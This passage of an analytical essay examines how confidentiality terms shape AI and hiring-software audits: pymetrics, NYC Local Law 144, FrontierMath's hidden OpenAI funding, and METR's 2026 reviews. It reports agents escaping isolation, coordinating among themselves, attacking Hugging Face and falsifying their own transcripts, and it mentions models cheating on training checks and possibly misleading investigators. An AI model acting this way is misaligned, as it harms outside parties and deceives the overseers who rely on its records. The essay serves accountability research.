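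The NDA covered pymetrics' code, data and internal manuals. Unlike OpenAI's terms, it did not cover the auditors' own findings. The confidentiality obligations ended after three years, even for trade secrets. The contract capped the university's liability at the fee, which was about a tenth of the automatic fine that Cybergenetics had wanted.

Wilson also had to sign a non-compete, promising not to take a job with any of pymetrics' competitors. A professor probably gives up little by making that promise, but a similar promise that covered consulting would be much harder for a firm whose business is auditing hiring software.

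The contract gave pymetrics thirty days to review any publication and have proprietary information removed. It could not edit the work or restrict its distribution in any other way, and if it missed the deadline, the university was free to publish. If the findings were bad, pymetrics could start fixing the problems and have the publication mention its efforts. This resembles the practice in computer security, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it.

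pymetrics used its right to remove material once in the final report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The section on how the company trains its models is missing, and a note in its place says that pymetrics requested this and directs readers to a version without the proprietary details.

### What the Northeastern team tested

Wilson and colleagues first read the code to see whether it applied the four-fifths rule as pymetrics described. It did, for two genders and five racial and ethnic groups, and the models did not use gender or race as inputs. The researchers then altered the training data to imitate a dishonest client, who might, for example, supply data from a staff of only white men or have one employee play the games fifty times under different names. They could not get a biased model past the checks.

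The researchers found a weaker point in the procedures around the code. The software let a data scientist skip the bias test and upload a model, and pymetrics' servers did not test models after upload. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They considered this reasonable protection because a malicious employee would need an accomplice.

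The most mathematical test examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. This could distort the results if some groups skipped more games or played differently, and the researchers found signs of both. Men's and women's results differed significantly on 19 or 30 of the 64 features the model could use, depending on the statistical test. The researchers therefore filled the gaps in the test data with more accurate methods and ran the bias check again. The model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, a range that included the 50th and 70th percentiles pymetrics usually used.

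Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they assumed that the company had given them genuine code and data, though they also watched a data scientist build and release a model. Their results applied only to the standard product as it stood that summer. They could not directly check whether the people in pymetrics' bias-testing data, typically more than 10,000 past players, resembled the applicants for a given job. The company showed them its own study of about 40,000 applicants, which they found somewhat reassuring.

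The auditors also did not test whether the games identify good workers, because they felt unqualified to judge that. pymetrics presented its evidence to them confidentially, and they urged the company to publish the results. The NDA kept this evidence out of the report, though it is probably what an applicant who failed the games would most want to see.

### Whether a developer can buy approval

Many auditors distrust this kind of arrangement. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools. One complained that companies usually let in people "who are willing to say nice things" about their technology. A journalist said that inside access "can actually be a trap", because an invited auditor sees very little, while an outsider can study the system's effects on people. Ojewale and colleagues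 also warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make a bad practice look respectable.

Wilson and colleagues accepted that taking pymetrics' money would raise legitimate doubts about their objectivity, but they took it because they thought unpaid work would set a worse precedent. If only unpaid audits counted as independent, few academics or journalists could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. As precautions, the money went to the university as a grant, and the team kept its tests secret from pymetrics. These steps make it hard to buy a particular result, but they do less about an auditor's hope of being hired again, which probably matters more to a consultancy than to a professor.

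ORCAA's report doesn't discuss the firm's fee. It offers the defence that HireVue didn't have to seek an audit, and that fairness work has few firm rules and consists mostly of continual improvement. The report calls the voluntary audit evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias". It may have been, but a company worried about its reputation would also have had reason to commission one.

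The choice of questions seems to me a bigger problem than the payment. Before starting, the Northeastern team agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations such as Black women, for whom a tool can fail even if it passes for women and for Black applicants separately. pymetrics was interested in those combinations, but all parties worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard beyond the regulations could lead to a lawsuit. Wilson and colleagues argue that a precise, documented claim made a clear verdict possible. That is partly fair, but auditors with a right to publish still can't report results for tests that weren't run.

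Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, those four contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. That claim is easier to believe because the Northeastern team alone wrote the separate final report.

Auditing entirely from outside also has drawbacks. Ojewale and colleagues recount that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering that pymetrics' servers did not repeat the bias test.

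### New York City makes audits compulsory

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law makes employers responsible for meeting these requirements even when another company built the software.

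According to DLA Piper's *New York City set to enforce AI law*, an auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A fee for the audit evidently doesn't count as one. HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired DCI Consulting Group to audit its algorithms under the city's proposed rules. Fines start at $375 and reach $1,500 for a third violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

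However, the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might still face a discrimination claim under other laws. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. An employer that considers its recruiters' judgment more important can decide to publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether that judgment really is more important. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

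Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. They knew of no enforcement action by the city.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's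 newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Catching these violations matters most, but complaints are unlikely to reveal them because applicants often don't know that software screened them. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but the Washington Legal Foundation was still writing about gaps in enforcement in August 2026.

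### What a published summary leaves secret

Cofone and Strandburg wanted figures on how decisions are distributed across social groups to be public by default, and Local Law 144 gives applicants a limited version of this. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. People who read HireVue's audit report in 2021 got no such figures, even if they accepted the company's terms.

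But readers may learn little from the figures about the employer that posts them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools with apparently identical results. Someone rejected by JetBlue can't tell how many of the applicants in its audit applied there. The researchers could not identify the job concerned in 62% of the audits. For tools that score applicants, the law requires audits to report how many in each group scored above the median, but the employer's cut-off may be much higher, and the employer can keep it private.

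Missing data adds more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured. They consider that unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else.

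Local Law 144 requires employers to publish only a summary, so the full audit can stay private. The law also doesn't specify how much access an auditor must have, and the published audits rarely mention the auditor's access. Readers of a summary usually cannot tell whether the auditor examined the software at all, whereas the pymetrics report discloses which files the researchers opened and what they promised in return.

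## FrontierMath and the agreement that hid a benchmark's funder

HireVue and pymetrics did not hide that they had paid for their audits. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, published a mathematics test called FrontierMath without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's funding.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of questions for comparing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and the best models of the time solved no more than 2% of them. The problems had to stay secret because a model trained on a problem and its answer can later score well by recalling the answer. Most answers are numbers or formulas, so a computer can mark them. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced another mathematics benchmark, notes that this format also suits reinforcement learning,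 a training method that rewards a model for correct answers.

In most audits, the developer worries that the auditor will leak its secrets. With FrontierMath, Epoch held secrets that were valuable to the developers whose models it tested, and its contract gave most of those secrets to one of the developers.

### What came out, and when

A confidentiality agreement can hide the material under examination, the terms of the work, or the relationship itself. The public learned of the relationship behind FrontierMath in December 2024 and of the main terms in January 2025. Nearly all the problems are still secret.

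Epoch AI gave its fullest account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

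OpenAI reported that day that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". The word "support" was vague, and Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

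In January an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians who was funding the benchmark, as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. A few days later Epoch acknowledged in its fuller account that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Besiroglu had already said that Epoch told some of them the project had a sponsor, without naming it, but did not do so systematically. The contract therefore explains why contributors weren't told OpenAI's name, but Epoch was responsible for not telling many of them that there was a sponsor.

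The contributors had signed NDAs of their own, which covered only the problems. According to the LessWrong post, most of them believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them.

### What OpenAI could see and what it promised

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could read every problem and solution except a planned holdout set of 50 problems, whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

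OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal, according to Besiroglu, and Epoch's fuller account does not mention it. A verbal promise can be legally binding, but its terms are hard to prove. A written promise would have been easier to prove, though Epoch would still have had no way to inspect OpenAI's training data.

Epoch also described the holdout set inconsistently. Besiroglu first called it "unseen-by-OpenAI" and wrote as if it already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it, and the fuller account then revealed that OpenAI would receive the problem statements. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the fifty problems, while its competitors could not read them. He was right that such a set can't rule out deliberate cheating,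 but it does offer some protection against carelessness, since a company can't accidentally train a model on solutions it doesn't have.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a developer that promises not to train on the problems could still benefit from using them in other ways. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a model, tests each one on FrontierMath and releases the best. None of the ten has trained on the problems, but the company chose the winner partly for its success on them, so the published score will be somewhat inflated. Frequent testing would also show the company which research ideas improve mathematical reasoning. The company would learn much less if Epoch kept the problems and tested only finished models.

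OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when Meyer's article appeared on 21 January. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, then wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". He said it had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If this is accurate, it answers both the worry that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems and the worry that it used them to choose between versions. The account is plausible because Epoch had launched the benchmark only six weeks before the o3 announcement, but outsiders could not verify it.

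### What the secrecy cost contributors and readers

Some contributors cared who would use their work. One mathematician, commenting on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, had guessed from the start that the sponsor was probably OpenAI. They thought the project offered a worse trade-off between AI safety and AI capabilities than their other research, and drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it. They were later glad they had stayed. Contributors who had not guessed the sponsor could not consider it when deciding whether to stay. Some may also have accepted lower pay from a nonprofit than they would have asked of OpenAI.

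Readers could not judge Epoch's conflict of interest, since they did not know that it depended on OpenAI for money while it ran a test that could make OpenAI's models look good or bad. Readers of the pymetrics audit, by contrast, knew who had paid for it and could discount the findings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the FrontierMath case as a failure of institutional independence and calls for clearer disclosure of funding. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and asked OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and how it had used the problems.

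OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for discretion. Rivals who saw its name on a hard mathematics benchmark could have guessed that it expected its next model to be good at mathematics. That might justify withholding the name until the launch, but it is a weak reason to let readers think that no developer could see the problems. Epoch could have negotiated for a sentence in the paper saying that an unnamed AI company had paid for the benchmark and could read most of it. That would have revealed nothing technical about o3. The existence of a sponsor seems unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, but an NDA can cover it anyway.

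Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open with contributors. A small organisation may find that difficult when a sponsor is paying for the project, and the best time to insist is before signing, when the sponsor can still withdraw.

### Whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores

Romer wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. The model scored about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025).

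This large gap is weak evidence of cheating because the two tests differed. OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have let the model compute for longer or given it better supporting software. The two organisations also tested different versions of o3. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that, according to Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, the company had optimised o3 for speed and everyday use after its own test. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on that result: "We lack full insight into their methods." The 25.2% may well be an honest score, but Epoch's test of a different version could not confirm it.

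A better check is to compare a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch withheld. If OpenAI's access helped, its models should do better on the first group. Epoch has published this comparison for two later models, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems.

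| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the opposite pattern on Tiers 1–3, but neither of its differences is statistically significant. Epoch had withheld the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in those tiers, too few to rule out a modest advantage. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. More importantly, OpenAI built these models after the controversy, when it knew that Epoch could make this comparison, so the results can't establish what happened with o3.

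Errors in the problems probably distorted the scores more than any misuse by OpenAI. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the errors must have unfairly lowered models' scores, since Epoch had already found two problems in January 2026 on which it had wrongly marked models down. Secrecy probably helped the errors last, because only Epoch, its contributors and OpenAI could check most of the problems, while thousands of mathematicians could have checked a public set.

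### What Epoch changed

In January 2025, Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they took part. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its work for AI companies, including a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. The page gives dollar amounts for most donations but none for the company contracts, so readers still can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI.

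OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, this time openly. In spring 2025 thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to finish the problems, and each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve earned its author $7,500. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that contributors signed an NDA requiring them to discuss the problems only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in case an AI system scanned their email and learned from it. OpenAI received 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. Epoch kept the statements and solutions of the other 20, which largely addresses Romer's objection for that tier.

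OpenAI could still gain access to even these 20 problems, because Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering them on the ChatGPT website, which sends them to OpenAI's servers. Epoch used a similar method in 2026 to test a Google system for mathematical research, entering the problems and collecting the answers itself. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the developers did not see the problems or watch the system work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. This kind of test still relies on the developer not to look at the problems on its own servers, but it is much stricter than giving the developer a copy of the problems and solutions.

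Epoch discloses more about its newer benchmarks. One consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, such as finding a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Epoch publishes the problems and keeps private only the programs that check proposed solutions, called verifiers. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* names it in the first line. Epoch sells access to the verifiers and has committed to offering it uniformly and non-exclusively. A buyer whose AI solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this benchmark, although OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026. OpenAI's rivals can now get the same access, but Epoch still earns money from a company whose models it tests.

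*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also removed the need for secret verifiers. The benchmark contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Anyone can download the problems and the testing software, and there is no answer sheet to leak. In the first test, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none.

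This openness has drawbacks. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the scores may understate its mathematical ability. The method also works only where software can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, which excludes most questions about whether an AI system is fair or safe.

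## METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic and the dispute over publication

For a time, Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI kept even OpenAI's involvement secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also works under confidentiality terms, but its 2026 reports describe those terms, so readers can compare what METR saw with what it could publish.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its test of GPT-5 before the model's release. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though it had to take OpenAI's word for some things. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's GPT-5 report before publication. In 2026 METR also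 tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

By early 2026 METR was also reviewing the companies themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could turn against their developers. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, "but had no editorial control".

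METR also reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments. In March, METR (2026) assessed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted report and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. Confidentiality terms did not prevent METR from publishing this unfavourable verdict. METR also drew on non-public information from a previous review. Doing so would be risky under a permitted-use clause as broad as the one in OpenAI's excerpts.

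### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to message one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. METR disclosed that OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

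The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their full chains of thought. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. They also could not run new tests on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

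The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six of the seven resembled questions on a list METR had recently published for investigating this kind of incident. The investigation left out three topics on that list: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

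An auditor who depends on the developer for records has to check whether any are missing. During METR's first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, METR took 100 random messages from the message board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the agents for only three of the 15 messages. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

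OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time METR could trace 99 of 100 random messages to agents in its collection. METR discovered only on the third visit, with these additional records, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another.

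METR's right to state the limits of its evidence probably helped it get these records. In its first draft, METR said it could not draw confident conclusions from the data it had, and in its second, it warned that it might be missing important events. OpenAI could have let METR publish either warning, but both times it invited the investigators back. An auditor has less bargaining power if its contract forbids it to describe gaps in its access.

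OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name, figures on how often the agents' computing environments had reset, and part of METR's method for estimating how long the resets lasted. It said all of this was intellectual property.

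These removals hardly weakened METR's account of what the agents did. The report still runs to dozens of pages and includes a timeline, the agents' motives and many of their messages. Readers who want to know why the agents behaved this way lose more, because OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR marked where that context had been.

OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR stood by its substantive claims, but it disclosed that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. I think this disclosure is at least as important as the list of redactions, because no contract term can stop an auditor from softening its own report.

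Some of the other limits came from having to work on OpenAI's premises in limited time. The investigators could not return to the transcripts while they finished the report elsewhere. In one case they could not confirm whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment that it appeared to have agreed to. The transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

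METR published its review on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report on the incident. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims, as METR and Redwood also stated in a summary of the work. METR's involvement is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's account is accurate.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its other large review of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can check the systems' safety. A company can see signs of this in its internal data long before the public can.

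The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing figures, computing budgets and test results for released and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

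METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

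The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's, since much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers.

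The terms resembled those of the OpenAI investigation, but the result looked quite different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, with the stated aim of withholding confidential details that could help other developers speed up their own work.

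METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes METR's summary a weaker substitute for the evidence, because other experts might interpret the evidence differently if they could see it.

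The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

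Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who had only the public report would have had much less basis for that second judgment. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison, since it could have removed the private figures from the review.

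### What the companies promised and what they sought

While METR was working at Anthropic, the two companies were publicly promising outside evaluators more freedom. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the source of both quotations, reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two anonymous people familiar with the talks.

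OpenAI had set out its position in more detail on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reports that the document listed four areas for assessment and seven principles for carrying it out. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

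Delaying publication so that a developer can fix problems makes sense for some findings. If an assessor discovers a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, publishing it immediately would mainly help attackers. The thirty-day review in the pymetrics contract had a similar purpose. But a finding that AI research has accelerated or that a safety report is unconvincing gives attackers no flaw to exploit, so delaying it protects nobody. A long delay could also let a developer release a model before customers learn what the assessor found.

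According to Reuters, the companies mainly feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. This concern is reasonable, since METR alone has worked with four competing developers. An evaluator who learns that one company's training method works well could save another company months of experiments just by telling it so, without copying any files.

METR (2026) says it guards against leaks by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a small internal group may see. This reduces the harm that any one employee can do, but a developer still has to trust METR to follow its rules.

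The negotiators discussed two further safeguards, one of which was to have the developer's employees observe evaluators as they worked. Cybergenetics wanted something similar for the expert who would read its code. An observer may stop someone from photographing a screen, but not from remembering what they read. Employees may also be less willing to criticise the company in interviews if a colleague is observing.

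The other safeguard would prevent an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Its effect depends on whether it applies to people or to organisations. METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August and returned to OpenAI's offices on 15 August. A rule for individuals would have required METR to use separate teams, which is a modest burden for an organisation with enough staff. METR would have had to give up one of the two reviews if the rule applied to organisations. Few organisations can do this work, so an organisation-wide rule could leave some developers without an experienced evaluator.

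### How the positions moved

Until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over publication, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. That exception could cover a lot of work, because embedded assessment is new. Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, only in September. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but the developer could correct factual errors without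 the power to block the report.

OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and reviewers could say when it had made large cuts. This was a change from its 2025 contract excerpts, which required written approval before any publication. OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside assessors in November.

Part of the dispute is about what "editorial control" means. A developer might have the right to approve a report, change its wording, remove secrets from it, or only comment on a draft. METR said in its posts about its four-company pilot that the companies had no editorial control, even though they could decide which non-public evidence appeared. If the term is used that way, a developer can keep Amodei's promise and still remove most of the evidence.

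Something close to that happened in November, when METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, disagreed with the company in a separate review, and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish "key findings", and METR did, but in the words Reuters quoted he did not promise that readers would see the reasons for them. Such control over publication might suit a developer that wanted a favourable verdict without close scrutiny, though one that wanted to bury bad news would prefer much more.

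### When the evidence of risk is also a trade secret

Better wording could settle only some of these disagreements. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the information the companies consider most valuable can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Details about training are the clearest example of this overlap.

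A developer might train a model on thousands of programming tasks and reward it whenever an automated checker accepts its answer. If some tasks are impossible but the checker is easy to fool, the model may learn to cheat. To judge how serious the problem is, an auditor would want to know which tasks the developer used, how many were impossible, how the checker worked and how long the training lasted. A rival would want nearly the same information, because it also shows how to build a capable model.

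In the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily accepted assignments from one another. METR could not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about the internal model's training. As a result, readers can learn in detail how the agents cooperated but cannot tell whether OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in this way.

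OpenAI acknowledges in its September document that such questions matter. Constantin reports that the company asks assessors to examine whether training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. An assessor who publicly answered "yes" without giving any details would still do much better than one who stayed silent. But other developers may use similar methods, and they would need some of the details to avoid the same mistake. Secrecy about a dangerous training method can therefore make the whole industry less safe, even if the developer that discovered the problem fixes it.

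The Anthropic case is harder, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was studying. If METR had explained exactly what made Anthropic's research faster, other developers could have copied it and sped up too. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is therefore partly a safety argument. A company that only wanted to stay ahead would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell from the redacted report which motive mattered more.

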